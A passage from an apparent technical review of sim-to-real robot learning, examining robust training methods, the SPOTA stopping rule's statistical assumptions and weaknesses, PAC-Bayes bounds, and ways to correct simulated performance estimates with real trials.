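Doubling every push quadruples the denominator, so the ratio rises only if the cost more than quadruples. Lee and Lee tested this objective on simulated pendulums balanced on a cart, with 20 training runs per method. Under a constant sideways force of 4, a double pendulum fell in 8% of trials with their policies and in 54% to 100% with policies from five other methods, including domain randomisation and the adversary of Pinto and colleagues. At forces up to 2, even random pushes during training gave better results than the unregulated adversary. But on an easier single pendulum, the new objective had no advantage. With no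 disturbance, its policies had a cost of 1.91, compared with 0.59 for the older adversary.

### Cautious policies on real robots

Some recent work has taken these methods onto hardware. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, trained an adversary that disturbs the sensor readings, commands and motor torques of a simulated Unitree G1. They limited the size of each disturbance and also charged the adversary a penalty for each moment at which it interfered, so it learned to wait for weak moments such as the first step onto a staircase. The comparison policy trained with random disturbances of the same kinds and sizes. On the real robot, with 20 attempts per terrain, the success rates were:

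| Terrain | Random disturbances | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 55% | 90% |
| Stairs | 45% | 85% |
| Gravel | 70% | 90% |
| Sand | 70% | 90% |
| Grass | 80% | 95% |

That is 64 successes out of 100 against 90, a difference too large to be due to chance variation between attempts. However, adversarial training started from an already trained policy, so the extra training could account for part of the difference. In simulation, Zhang and colleagues also tried an adversary that interfered all the time. The policy became over-cautious, and in undisturbed conditions it lost more performance than the policy trained with random disturbances. Setting the penalty too high was also harmful, because the adversary then hardly interfered.

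Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, used CVaR on a real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. Their training maximises the average return, as usual, but requires the CVaR to stay above a threshold that rises as the policy improves. This keeps the good trials in use, which EPOpt discards. They compared ordinary PPO with policies whose constraint covered the worst 25% or the worst 5% of returns:

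| Policy | Time on flat ground | Success on ramp | Success on grass with hidden obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12 s | 30% | 55% |
| Worst 25% | 15 s | 70% | 60% |
| Worst 5% | 18 s | 55% | 85% |

All three policies succeeded every time on flat ground, where caution only made the robot slower. The most cautious policy did best on the grass but not on the ramp, where its short steps often failed to carry it up. The paper reports 15 trials per setting, and 15 trials cannot produce a rate of exactly 55% or 85%, so these rates are approximate at best.

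Since no level of caution was best everywhere, Zeng and Dixit let the robot choose among the three policies as it walked, based on the rewards it had collected from each. On flat ground and on the ramp, it settled on the highest-scoring policy within about two minutes. On the grass, it soon stopped using the most cautious policy, which had kept it upright most often, because the reward mainly measured how well it followed its speed commands. Zeng and Dixit list this as a limitation.

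## A rule for when to stop training: the SPOTA algorithm

EPOpt and adversarial training change which policy training favours, but the engineer still has to decide how many simulators to train on and when to stop. Muratore and colleagues designed SPOTA (Simulation-based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment) to make that decision without any data from the real robot. SPOTA trains a policy on a few random simulators, then retrains copies of it on other simulators to measure how much they improve. If they improve only a little, training ends; otherwise, SPOTA starts another round with more simulators.

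### Candidates and references

One round of the 2019 version goes as follows. The numbers in parentheses are the settings for the first round on the ball balancer.

1. Draw n_c domains at random from the chosen distribution (5).
2. Train one policy on all of them together. This is the candidate, which may end up on the robot.
3. Draw n_r fresh domains (1), copy the candidate and train the copy on them. The result is a reference policy.
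4. Repeat step 3 with new domains until there are n_G references (20).
5. Run the candidate and each reference on that reference's own domains, with n_J trials per domain (120). The reference's average return minus the candidate's is one estimated gap.
6. Replace any negative gaps.
7. Compute an upper confidence bound on the average gap, the UCBOG.
8. If the bound is at most β (50), stop and keep the candidate. Otherwise increase n_c and n_r and return to step 1.

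Any policy-search algorithm can do the training in steps 2 and 3. Muratore and colleagues used TRPO in 2018 and PPO in 2019.

The comparison in step 5 favours the references, because each was trained on the domains used for the comparison, which the candidate has never seen. Suppose all five of the candidate's simulators happened to have efficient gearboxes, and the gearbox in a new simulator passes on only 62% of the motor's effort. The candidate might earn 610 there and its retrained copy 730, a gap of 120. A candidate that had learned a more general behaviour might earn 700, leaving a gap of 30. As in the catapult example, the average estimated gap equals the true optimality gap plus the simulation optimisation bias, if each reference is the best policy for its domains.

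In step 5, the program gives both policies the same random seeds, so they face the same starting positions and sensor noise. This makes the estimated difference between their returns much more precise. Suppose each policy's return has a standard deviation of 100 across trials, mostly because some starting positions are harder, and that with shared seeds the two policies' returns have a correlation of 0.9. The average difference over 120 trials then has a standard error of about 4, compared with about 13 for separate seeds.

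Sometimes a reference does worse than the candidate on the reference's own domain, which makes the gap negative. This could not happen with a single domain and a perfect optimiser, since the reference could have stayed the same as the candidate, but PPO doesn't guarantee this. In 2018, Muratore and colleagues set negative gaps to zero, the lowest value an optimality gap can have. They considered trying the other references on the same domain first, but decided against it for simplicity and to save computing time. The 2019 version does try them, and uses zero only if none of them beats the candidate.

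For example, five gaps of −30, −10, 10, 30 and 50 average 10. The 2018 rule replaces the two negative gaps with 0, which raises the average to 18. If another reference beats the candidate by 5 on the first domain, the 2019 rule replaces −30 with 5 and −10 with 0, which raises the average to 19. Both rules make the test stricter by raising the estimate.

Muratore and colleagues attribute negative gaps to poor references. But from the second round on, each reference trains on several domains, and even a perfect reference can do worse than the candidate in some of them. For example, the policy with the best average return over two domains might beat the candidate by 40 in one and lose to it by 20 in the other. Its average advantage is 10, but replacing the −20 with zero raises the average to 20.

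### From gaps to a bound

Another draw of domains would have given a different average gap, so SPOTA adds a safety margin. It estimates the margin with the bootstrap, a statistical method that treats the observed gaps as a stand-in for all the gaps it might have observed. If there are N gaps, the program draws N values from them at random, with repeats allowed, and averages them. It does this 1,000 times. The bound is

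UCBOG = 2Ḡ − Q_α

where Ḡ is the average of the original gaps and Q_α is the α-quantile of the bootstrap averages. With α = 0.05, about 5% of the bootstrap averages lie at or below Q_α.

The formula is easier to understand as Ḡ + (Ḡ − Q_α). About 5% of bootstrap averages fall below Ḡ by more than the distance Ḡ − Q_α. If the observed average scatters around the true average in the same way, it will fall below the true average by more than that distance about 5% of the time. Adding the distance to Ḡ should therefore give a value above the true average about 95% of the time.

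Suppose the gaps are 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40, so Ḡ = 20. One bootstrap draw might be 10, 10, 30, 0 and 20, with an average of 14. There are only 5⁵ = 3,125 possible draws, so it is possible to count them all instead of sampling. In 126 of them (4.0%) the average is 8 or less, and in 247 (7.9%) it is 10 or less. The 5% quantile is therefore 10, and

UCBOG = 2 · 20 − 10 = 30

With β = 50, SPOTA would stop. With β = 25 it would continue, even though the average gap is only 20.

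Five gaps are too few for the bootstrap to be reliable. A conventional interval based on Student's t distribution, which allows for small samples, would put the bound at about 35. SPOTA always has at least 20 gaps, so the difference matters less. Replacing negative gaps distorts the distribution of the gaps, so Muratore and colleagues ruled out methods that rely on a standard error and chose this form of the bootstrap.

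The choice of β depends on the scale of the reward. On the ball balancer, a flawless trial earns a discounted return of about 865, so a β of 50 allows an average loss of about 6% of that return. The 2018 version used a relative threshold, 15% of the candidate's best average return in any domain.

### Twenty-one training runs per round

Each round trains one candidate and 20 references. In the first round, the candidate uses the 20,000 simulated trials counted earlier. Each reference trains on one domain instead of five, so it uses 4,000, or 80,000 for all of them. The candidate's share of the training trials is

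1 / (1 + n_G · n_r / n_c) = 1 / (1 + 20 · 1/5) = 1/5

The comparisons add at least 4,800 more trials. In each later round, n_c grows by five and n_r by one, so the candidate's share stays at a fifth. The total rises to 200,000 trials in the second round and 300,000 in the third. Three rounds would take four weeks of continuous balancing on a real device. A simulator is much faster, and the references can train in parallel because they don't depend on each other.

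All 100,000 trials of the first round could have gone into one policy trained on 25 domains instead of five. For the catapult, that would reduce the sampled optimum's expected gap from 5.7 m to about 1 m. Muratore and colleagues accept that training a single policy this way would most likely make it more robust, but they argue that nobody could then estimate how far it falls short.

One can check for overfitting with fewer trials by running the finished policy on new domains, without training anything. With 20 domains and 120 trials on each, this takes 2,400 trials and shows how much the score drops outside the training set. But a policy that is equally mediocre everywhere would pass, since its score would hardly drop. SPOTA uses the other 80,000 trials to search for a better policy.

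### Older stopping rules

The comparison with references comes from the multiple replications procedure of Mak, Morton and Wood, whose bounding argument appeared earlier with the catapult. Planners have used it for vehicle routing, supply chains and the containment of polluted groundwater, among other problems. Bayraksan and Morton (2009), in *Assessing Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs via Sampling*, set it out step by step. The user supplies a proposed solution, draws a fresh sample of n outcomes, finds the best solution for that sample and records how much better it does there than the proposed one, on average. After 20 to 30 repetitions, the upper bound on the optimality gap is

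Ḡ + t · s / √n_g

where n_g is the number of repetitions, Ḡ is the average of the n_g recorded differences, s is their standard deviation, and t comes from Student's t distribution.

The bias in the sampled optima makes this bound cautious, but less so as the sample grows and the bias shrinks. Bayraksan and Morton (2005), in *Assessing Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs*, tested the bound on the newsvendor problem, in which a seller buys newspapers before knowing the day's demand. They aimed for bounds that held 90% of the time. In 10,000 tests, the bounds held 98.7% of the time with samples of 50 and 92.7% with samples of 1,000.

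They also showed that one or two repetitions can be enough if the samples are large, which suggests that a version of SPOTA with fewer references and more domains for each could need less computation. Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the sampled values evenly over each parameter's range, might also save computation. *Variance Reduction for Sequential Sampling in Stochastic Programming* (Park, Stockbridge and Bayraksan, 2020) reports that it reduces the random variation in gap estimates, and has often reduced their bias too, with almost no extra computation. SPOTA draws its domains independently and uses neither idea.

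The multiple replications procedure assesses one fixed solution once. SPOTA repeats the assessment on one candidate after another until one passes, which gives a poor candidate more chances to pass by luck. Morton's 1994 report *Stopping Rules for a Class of Sampling-Based Stochastic Programming Algorithms*, which became a journal article in 1998, studied this problem. Its rule is to stop the first time the estimated gap falls below zero and then claim that the true gap is at most some ε.

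Morton tested the rule on artificial estimates whose true gap stayed exactly at the limit, ε = 1/3, for K checks before falling to zero. A stop during those K checks counted as an error. With 25 observations per check, the chance of an error in any single check is about 5%. Over 1,000 repetitions, the rule stopped correctly in the following proportions:

| Checks before the gap closes | 25 observations each time | Growing samples |
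|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61.3% | 99.4% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 99.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.0% | 99.3% |

The growing samples follow a formula:

n_k ≥ (σ/ε)² · (c + 2p · ln² k)

Here n_k is the number of observations at check k, σ is their standard deviation, and c and p are constants chosen so that the chances of a wrong stop, summed over all checks, stay below α. The required number of observations grows slowly. In one of Morton's examples, it is 78 at the first check, 91 at the tenth and 189 at the thousandth. A single check with the same precision would need 21, so allowing for repeated checks nearly quadruples the number needed at the first one.

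Bayraksan and Morton (2011), in *A Sequential Sampling Procedure for Stochastic Programming*, extended the idea to gap estimates of the kind SPOTA uses. Their procedure stops when the estimated gap is at most h′ times its sample standard deviation, plus a tiny constant. It then claims a slightly larger bound, with a multiplier h greater than h′. They proved that it will eventually stop, and that with large enough samples the claimed bound holds with at least the chosen probability. The main conditions, as their 2009 tutorial and Park and colleagues describe them, are:

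- The method that proposes solutions comes as close as desired to a true optimum if it runs long enough.
- The comparison solution does at least as well on the test sample as the true optimum would, which normally means solving the sampled problem exactly.
- The observations vary in a regular enough way for averages to behave almost normally, without too many extreme values.
- The samples used to assess a solution are independent of those used to find it.

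SPOTA meets the last condition because it samples fresh domains for every reference, but PPO cannot guarantee either of the first two. SPOTA also lacks the margin between its stopping threshold and the bound it claims. Neither SPOTA paper cites these two stopping rules, although the 2018 paper thanks Morton for answering questions.

### When the references are too weak

Muratore and colleagues state that the true optimality gap lies below the UCBOG with a probability of approximately 1 − α. This depends on the references being good. If a reference falls short of the best policy for its own domains by L on average, then before any negative gaps are replaced,

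average estimated gap = true gap + SOB − L

The estimate is too high, which is the safe direction, only while L is smaller than the simulation optimisation bias. For the catapult, this bias is 30.1 m with one planet per reference and 0.9 m with 30. If the optimiser misses the best score by 3 m, the estimate is about 27 m too high with one planet and about 2 m too low with 30. Adding domains makes the comparison more accurate, but it also reduces the margin that protects against a poor optimiser.

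Because the bias shrinks, the UCBOG can also fall from round to round even if the candidate doesn't improve. The best possible catapult setting, 1.245, has an average estimated gap of 30.1 m when each reference trains on one planet and 14.4 m when each trains on two. A threshold of 20 m would typically reject this setting in the first round and could accept it in the second.

SPOTA's references start as copies of the candidate, so they tend to share its weaknesses. Suppose the candidate has learned to let the ball roll back and forth until it slowly settles. Retraining may adjust the voltages to each new domain and gain 15 points each time, while a different policy that stops the ball at once would gain 200. If none of the 20 retraining runs finds that policy, the UCBOG is around 20 and SPOTA stops. If the optimiser is broken and retraining changes nothing, every gap is zero, so the UCBOG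 is also zero and SPOTA would accept any candidate.

Bayraksan and Morton found a version of this problem even with exact solvers. In one of their examples from 2005, the proposed solution is the worst possible, but it looks like the best in 24% of samples of size 50. In those samples, the comparison solution is identical to the proposed one, so a method that uses only one sample gives a gap of zero with no margin of error. Its supposed 90% bound therefore holds at most 76% of the time. The same thing happened in a model of electricity generation, where one suboptimal plan looked like the best in about 45% of samples, even at a sample size of 500.

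Such a coincidence is very unlikely to affect all 20 independent references. But they all start from the same candidate, so they can all get stuck where it is, and adding more references doesn't prevent this. Training a few references from random weights would be a useful check. It would take longer, and some would probably end up worse than the candidate, but a single much better one would show that the candidate was stuck.

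### When the gaps are not independent

In the first round each reference has one domain, so there are 20 gaps from 20 separate training runs. In the fifth round each reference has five domains, so there are 100 gaps. The bootstrap treats these as independent observations, but if one training run goes badly, all five of its gaps may be too small.

If gaps from the same reference have a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the average is 1 + 4 · 0.3 = 2.2 times what the bootstrap assumes. A calculated margin of 10 should then be about 15. The calculated margin could also be too large, because a reference that does very well in one of its domains may do worse in another as a result, which makes the correlation negative.

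The multiple replications procedure avoids the problem by averaging the differences for each reference, then measuring how much those averages vary. SPOTA could do the same without extra computation by bootstrapping the 20 averages instead of the 100 separate gaps. The 2019 treatment of negative gaps would still leave some dependence between the averages, because one good reference can replace several others.

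### Testing until a candidate passes

The 95% guarantee applies only to one check of one candidate, so each round gives SPOTA another chance to stop by mistake. Suppose that every candidate has a true gap just above β and that the bound is wrong exactly 5% of the time. The probability that SPOTA has accepted one of them is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, after five rounds and about 40% after ten.

SPOTA collects more gaps in each round, and faster than Morton's formula requires, so it becomes increasingly unlikely to accept a candidate whose gap is far above β. The extra gaps help much less when the candidate's gap is just above β, because SPOTA's safety margin shrinks along with the random error, whereas Morton's margin ε stays fixed. The chance of a mistake there stays near 5%. In practice, SPOTA's risk per round may be well below 5%, since the simulation optimisation bias raises the estimates,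 particularly when each reference has only one or two domains. We can't tell how far below without knowing the bias and how good the references are.

Stopping at the first low estimate is a form of selection, much like picking the policy with the highest simulated score. For solutions found with an informal stopping rule, Morton suggests assessing the final one again on an independent sample. For SPOTA, that would mean training 20 more references for the accepted candidate and reporting the new bound, even if it exceeds β. The earlier rounds would then no longer affect the confidence level.

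### A small average can hide large losses

The UCBOG bounds the average gap over all domains. The 95% is the confidence in that bound, not the share of domains in which the loss stays below β. Both papers nevertheless state that if the UCBOG is at most β, then with a probability of about 1 − α the candidate loses no more than β when it moves to another domain from the same distribution.

For instance, suppose SPOTA measures 100 gaps, of which 95 are 10 and five are 500. The average is 34.5. The 5% quantile of the bootstrap averages is 19.8, which corresponds to two gaps of 500 in a draw of 100. The bound is

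UCBOG = 2 · 34.5 − 19.8 = 49.2

This is below the threshold of 50, so SPOTA stops. But in one domain in twenty, the policy loses 500 of a possible 865 points, which on the ball balancer could mean dropping the ball.

A limit on the loss in most domains requires a different calculation. If an engineer trained separate references on 59 fresh domains and every gap was 50 or less, they could be 95% confident that at least 95% of domains would give a gap that small. If fewer than 95% did, the chance of 59 such results in a row would be below 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. This test would take almost three times as many references as SPOTA trains per round, and a single gap above 50 would rule out the claim.

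A policy can have a small gap in every domain and still fail. The gap measures how much better another policy could do, so it is zero in a domain where every policy fails. If the simulated delay is so long that no controller can keep the ball on the plate, the candidate and the reference both score badly and the gap between them is small. An engineer therefore needs to look at the returns as well as the UCBOG.

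### Limitations that the designers acknowledge

Besides the assumption, mentioned earlier, that the simulators cover the real system, Muratore and colleagues list three limitations in the 2019 paper and suggest ways to deal with them:

- **The optimiser.** The estimate depends on how well training solves each problem, and model-free reinforcement learning cannot guarantee a very good solution. They suggest calculating references for single domains with classical control methods, such as the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR). This needs explicit equations for the system and a suitable reward, for example a quadratic one.
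- **Cost and settings.** SPOTA has many settings to choose and needs a great deal of computing. Both the reference training and the search for good settings can run in parallel.
- **The distribution.** SPOTA takes the distribution of domain parameters as given and makes no allowance for errors in its means or widths. One could adjust it using data from the real robot, as other researchers have done, but that gives up the aim of working without such data.

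The LQR suggestion would also help keep references from inheriting the candidate's weaknesses, because the controller is derived from the system's equations rather than from a copy of the candidate. It would suit the ball balancer, whose equations are known and whose reward contains a quadratic cost. It would be much harder to apply to a walking robot, whose feet repeatedly strike and leave the ground.

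Better references would still not reveal an error that every simulator shares, such as missing backlash.

### A bound without reference policies

Anirudha Majumdar and co-authors developed PAC-Bayes control (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), another way to obtain a guarantee from a finite set of environments. The engineer fixes a probability distribution over policies, the prior, before seeing any of the sampled environments. Training then produces a second distribution, the posterior, which favours policies that did well in N sampled environments. In a new environment, the robot uses a policy drawn at random from the posterior.

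If the cost of each trial lies between 0 and 1, a standard form of the bound is

average cost in new environments ≤ average cost in the sample + √[(KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N)]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far training has moved the posterior from the prior. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of sample. For KL = 5 and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.23 with 100 environments and 0.08 with 1,000. If a policy distribution fails in 10% of trials in 1,000 sampled environments, the bound therefore guarantees an average failure rate of at most 18% in new ones.

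This PAC-Bayes guarantee avoids several of SPOTA's difficulties. It doesn't require the best policy for any environment, so a poor optimiser makes the result worse but not invalid. It holds for a finite sample and accounts for training on the same environments, because a posterior that fits them too closely has a large KL divergence. It bounds how badly the policy will do, whereas SPOTA estimates how much better another policy could have done.

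The bound's main drawback is that it can be too loose to be useful. If training a large network moves the posterior so far that KL reaches 2,000, the square root is slightly above 1 even with 1,000 environments, and the bound guarantees nothing. Like the UCBOG, it also concerns an average over environments, and it applies only if new environments come from the same distribution as the sample. If the sample consists of simulators, the bound does not protect against an error that they all share.

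## SPOTA tested: a ball on a plate and a pole on a cart

Muratore and colleagues tested SPOTA entirely in simulation in 2018 and on two real machines in 2019. Both times they compared it with training on one fixed simulator and with EPOpt, which also randomises the simulator but has no stopping rule.

### A simulated arm holding a plate

In the 2018 study, Muratore and colleagues simulated a robot arm holding a plate with a ball on it. The policy receives ten numbers: the plate's two tilt angles, the ball's three coordinates, and the rate of change of each. It sends back an acceleration for each tilt angle. The ball starts near the edge, and the policy has ten seconds, or 500 steps, to bring it to the middle. Nine parameters varied between training domains:

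| Parameter | Values in training |
|---|---|
| Ball mass | 0.2 kg on average, standard deviation 0.05 kg |
| Ball radius | 8 cm on average, standard deviation 2 cm |
| Ball's centre of mass, in each of three directions | off-centre by 0 on average, standard deviation 8 mm |
| Coulomb (dry) friction coefficient | 0 to 0.6 |
| Rolling friction coefficient | 0 to 0.01 |
| Slip coefficient | 0 to 150 |
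| Delay before a command takes effect | 0 to 6 steps (up to 0.12 s) |

The experiments compared SPOTA with three other methods. The first was EPOpt with ε = 0.2, which the researchers had to retune because its published settings worked poorly here. The second was plain TRPO, trained on a single simulator with nominal parameter values. The third was the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), which multiplies each measurement by a fixed number and adds up the results. Those fixed numbers came from equations that did not include delay.

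The researchers scored each trial by its undiscounted return, which cannot exceed 500. They called a return above 350 excellent and one below 100 a complete failure.

One SPOTA policy was tested on grids of simulators that varied two parameters at a time, sometimes beyond the training range, with 180 trials per grid cell. It coped with every ball mass and large shifts in the ball's centre of mass. When both friction coefficients were too high, it tilted the plate too little to start the ball rolling. It often failed completely when the plate was very slippery and the delay was long. A solid ball that slides without rolling accelerates 40% faster down a slope than one that rolls. During a delay of 0.12 seconds, a ball moving at half a metre per second travels 6 cm, so the plate responds to where the ball used to be. Perhaps no policy could do well under these conditions, in which case the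 failures would add little to the estimated optimality gap.

The LQR could perform very well, but only where its equations were accurate, which they clearly were not when there was a delay. TRPO behaved much like the LQR in most tests. EPOpt trains on the worst cases, so as expected it did better than SPOTA at very low rolling friction, but it did worse in most other conditions.

The final upper bound for the SPOTA policy was 55.34, or about 11% of the maximum return of 500. With the discount factor of 0.998, a flawless trial has a return of only about 316, so the relative threshold of 15% would have been at most 47. The policy could therefore have passed only if the bound was computed from undiscounted returns.

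### Swapping the physics engine

Those tests all used Vortex, the engine in which the policies had trained. The researchers also trained policies in Vortex and ran them in Bullet, and vice versa, matching the parameters as closely as the two engines allowed. The learned policies did worse in the unfamiliar engine: TRPO could not maintain its performance, while SPOTA performed about as well as the LQR.

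The LQR did well in both engines. The test conditions favoured it by using exactly the parameter values for which it was designed. But TRPO had trained on those same values, so its loss was not simply due to a harder task. The LQR was calculated from equations rather than from trials in either engine, so it could not fit one engine's peculiarities.

Policies generally scored higher in Vortex, and Bullet seemed to have less friction even with identical coefficients. Each engine also has its own damping settings, which the researchers left unchanged. They could not trace the differences in detail because Vortex is closed-source and Bullet is poorly documented.

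Testing in Bullet after training in Vortex breaks SPOTA's assumption that training and test domains come from one distribution. The bound of 55.34 is for the average over Vortex simulators. If the only difference were that a friction coefficient of 0.3 in Bullet acted like 0.2 in Vortex, the Bullet domain would resemble one in the training range, and the bound might remain a rough guide. But the engines also calculate contact forces by different rules, so there may be no Vortex setting that behaves like Bullet. SPOTA's good result in Bullet is evidence that randomised training helps, but the bound did not predict it. A real robot differs from its simulator in the same way, usually by more.

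### Two real machines

In 2019, Muratore and colleagues tested SPOTA on the Quanser ball balancer described at the start and on Quanser's Cart-Pole, a motorised cart on a rail with a pole hinged to it. The Cart-Pole policy receives the cart's position, the pole's angle and their rates of change, and sets the motor voltage to keep the pole upright.

For each trial on the ball balancer, a conventional controller moved the ball to one of eight starting points, all equally far from the centre, and the policy then took over. The researchers used each starting point five times. On the Cart-Pole, another controller swung the pole up, and the policy took over once it was nearly vertical. The main figures were:

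| | Ball balancer | Cart-Pole |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters varied in training | 21 | 13 |
| Length of a training trial | 4 s | 5 s |
| Length of a real trial | 4 s | 8 s |
| Real trials per policy | 40 | 10 |
| Successes after training on the nominal model alone | 2 | 0 |
| SPOTA's stopping threshold β | 50 | 60 |
| Final UCBOG | 46.42 | 55.14 |
| Maximum discounted return in training | 865 | 918 |
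| Final UCBOG as a share of that maximum | 5.4% | 6.0% |

If the researchers again used undiscounted returns for the bound, the maximum returns are 2,000 and 2,500, and the shares fall to 2.3% and 2.2%. Either way, SPOTA estimated that retraining would improve the average simulated return only slightly.

The policies trained on the nominal model solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they failed in 48 of 50 trials. SPOTA and EPOpt policies succeeded in most cases. Muratore and colleagues suspect that the nominal value for the ball's viscous friction was wrong. They suggested checking this by training policies at several friction values and running each on the device, but considered it too time-consuming because every other parameter might then need the same test.

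All policies, including SPOTA's, lost more performance on the Cart-Pole. The researchers blame unmodelled effects between the rail and the cart's pinion, a small plastic gear that was badly worn. The simulator varied the pinion's radius, but its equations did not include play between worn teeth. A UCBOG cannot detect this kind of structural error. As a share of the maximum return, the bounds for the two machines were nearly the same, although the policies transferred much worse to the Cart-Pole.

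### Randomisation or the stopping rule?

The nominal policies failed too often for chance in the trials to explain it. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives 95% Wilson intervals, a standard measure of the uncertainty in a success rate, for experiments with ten trials. With no successes in ten, the interval runs from 0 to 28%. The same formula gives about 1% to 17% for two successes in 40. But the real-robot results appear to come from a single trained policy per method, and repeated trials of one policy are little evidence of how a policy from another training run would perform.

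The nominal policies were also a weak baseline, because the nominal parameter values came from the manufacturer. Muratore says in *Quantifying the Transferability of Sim-to-Real Control Policies* that a simple controller tuned by hand on the device can also solve the ball task, and that plain PPO solved it once the parameters had been carefully measured. Randomisation was therefore not the only way to make up for poor parameter values, but it also made the policy more robust to changes. In an early demonstration, a SPOTA policy balanced a ball that the researchers had cut open, filled with paper and glued shut, so that it rolled unevenly.

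Telling SPOTA and EPOpt apart would take far more data. According to *Physical AI*, distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per policy, at a 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By the same calculation, the better policy would have to succeed about 87% of the time to be reliably distinguished from 60% with 40 trials per policy, and nearly 100% of the time with ten. Returns carry more information than a count of successes. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a test with graded scores that needed 18 trials to establish a difference that would have taken 80 with success or failure alone.

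The experiments are good evidence for randomisation on two balancing tasks, but they hardly test SPOTA's stopping rule. EPOpt has no such rule, and its policies mostly transferred too. Even a clear win for SPOTA over EPOpt would not have shown that the rule works, because the two methods also train on different objectives. Muratore and colleagues report no real trials of candidates that SPOTA had rejected, so it is unknown whether those would have done worse.

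The simulation results raise a further doubt about the UCBOG. Over nine training runs on the simulated ball balancer, it fell on average from round to round, though it could rise within a single run. The runs used different settings, which makes the average fall hard to interpret. The share of negative gaps also grew during training, which Muratore and colleagues attribute to candidates and references becoming more alike as both train on more domains. SPOTA replaces every negative gap with a higher value, so the estimate depended increasingly on these replacements.

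### An experiment for the rule itself

Researchers could test the stopping rule directly by running the rejected candidates on the robot too. For example, they could run SPOTA ten times for the ball balancer, make each run continue for three rounds whatever its UCBOG, and save all 30 candidates. Testing each candidate once from each of the eight starting points would take 240 real trials, or 16 minutes of balancing. If the rule works, candidates with a low UCBOG should earn higher real returns.

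The comparison would have to be between candidates from the same round. Later candidates train on more domains, which should make them better and also tends to lower their UCBOG, because the simulation optimisation bias shrinks. UCBOG and performance could therefore be correlated across rounds even if the UCBOG were useless for judging a particular candidate.

Researchers should also test whether the rule is worth the extra computation. Three rounds use about 600,000 simulated training trials, mostly for references. For comparison, the researchers could train a control group of policies, using that many trials for each policy and drawing new simulators throughout. If those policies did just as well on the robot, SPOTA's only remaining benefit would be the bound, and the researchers would have to check whether the bound is correct. They could do this with the catapult, because its true optimality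 gap is easy to calculate and a computer can repeat the whole procedure thousands of times. If the 95% claim is right, the true gap should exceed the reported bound in no more than about 5% of the runs that stop.

A last group of candidates could train in simulators without the dead zone that models backlash. The UCBOG might well stay low while real returns dropped, and the size of the drop would indicate the risk of relying on the bound alone.

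### What became of the measure

Muratore's group soon turned to methods that use real data. *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (2020) cites the SOB as a reason why simulated scores are too high, but adjusts the distribution of simulators according to returns on the real device. Muratore's doctoral thesis, *Randomizing Physics Simulations for Robot Learning* (2021), reports that training on a fixed distribution tends to be slower, and to give worse performance at the nominal parameter values, than adapting the distribution to real data.

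The thesis also calls the SOB a measure of the reality gap, which is misleading because its definition involves no real robot. The later review by Muratore and colleagues classes the SOB as a measure of transferability and notes that, unlike the sim-vs-real correlation coefficient, it needs no real trials.

Other researchers have mostly cited the measure without testing it. In *Bridging the Simulation to Reality Gap in Robotics*, Vasios (2024) lists the SOB, the optimality gap and the UCBOG among the metrics for simulation-to-reality transfer. He writes that the UCBOG makes training converge in fewer steps, but neither SPOTA paper compares it with another stopping rule. He also repeats the papers' claim that reducing the optimality gap reduces the SOB, which the catapult example contradicts.

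Most of the other metrics that Vasios lists need real data. One is Liam Paull and Anthony Courchesne's learning reality gap, the number of real trials a simulation-trained policy needs to reach the required performance. Paull and Courchesne argue that a gap matters only in relation to a task, since a simulator can be wrong about much of the physics and still train a policy that works.

### Correcting the simulator's score with a few real trials

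Recent methods require some real trials but use simulation to get more information from them. They estimate how well a finished policy performs in reality, rather than how far it falls short of the best one. Without simulation, measuring a success rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 real trials, according to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run the policy in many simulated situations and reproduce a random subset of them with the real robot. Their estimate is

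real average ≈ average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score)

where the second average covers only the situations tested both ways. If a policy scores 0.80 in simulation but the real scores average 0.15 lower in the paired trials, the estimate is 0.65. It makes no difference whether a wrong parameter or missing physics caused the discrepancy, because the real trials measure its total effect.

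Simulation helps only if the differences vary less than the real scores do. When real and simulated scores have the same variance σ² and a correlation ρ, the variance of the difference is

2σ²(1 − ρ)

This is smaller than σ² only if ρ is above 0.5. Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm picking up about 120 different objects, mostly toy kitchen items, with 60 paired trials at a time. For one policy, the correlation was 0.72, and 700 extra simulations narrowed the confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.160. By the researchers' measure of savings, matching that with real trials alone would have taken over 25% more effort. For a second policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was over 20%. When they left out that policy's hardest starting position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulations did not help.

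*Sim2Val* (2025) uses a related technique, control variates, which gives the simulated scores less weight when they predict the real ones poorly. With the best weight and unlimited simulation, the variance of the estimate falls to 1 − ρ² times its original value, where ρ is the correlation between simulated and real scores. If ρ is 0.8, this factor is 0.36, so 40 real trials would be about as informative as 111. But the weight has to be estimated from the data, and Badithela and colleagues found in simulated tests that the resulting confidence intervals could contain the true value less often than they should. *X4Val* (2026) extends the technique to real and simulated trials that do not match, by training a network to predict real scores.

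The Cart-Pole would be a good candidate for pairing. Muratore and colleagues attribute much of the variation in its real returns to differences in how the swing-up controller left the pole. A simulator could replay each trial from its recorded starting state, so the estimate could account for easier and harder starts even if the simulator did not model the worn pinion.

### Betting on the next real trial

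Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, need neither matched trials nor an accurate simulator. Their program keeps a bank of different simulators, each of which predicts an average score and a variance. Before each real trial, it combines these into one predicted average m and one variance v. It then bets on whether the next real score will be above or below its current estimate τ, with a stake of

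b = λ|m − τ| / v, up to a maximum of 1

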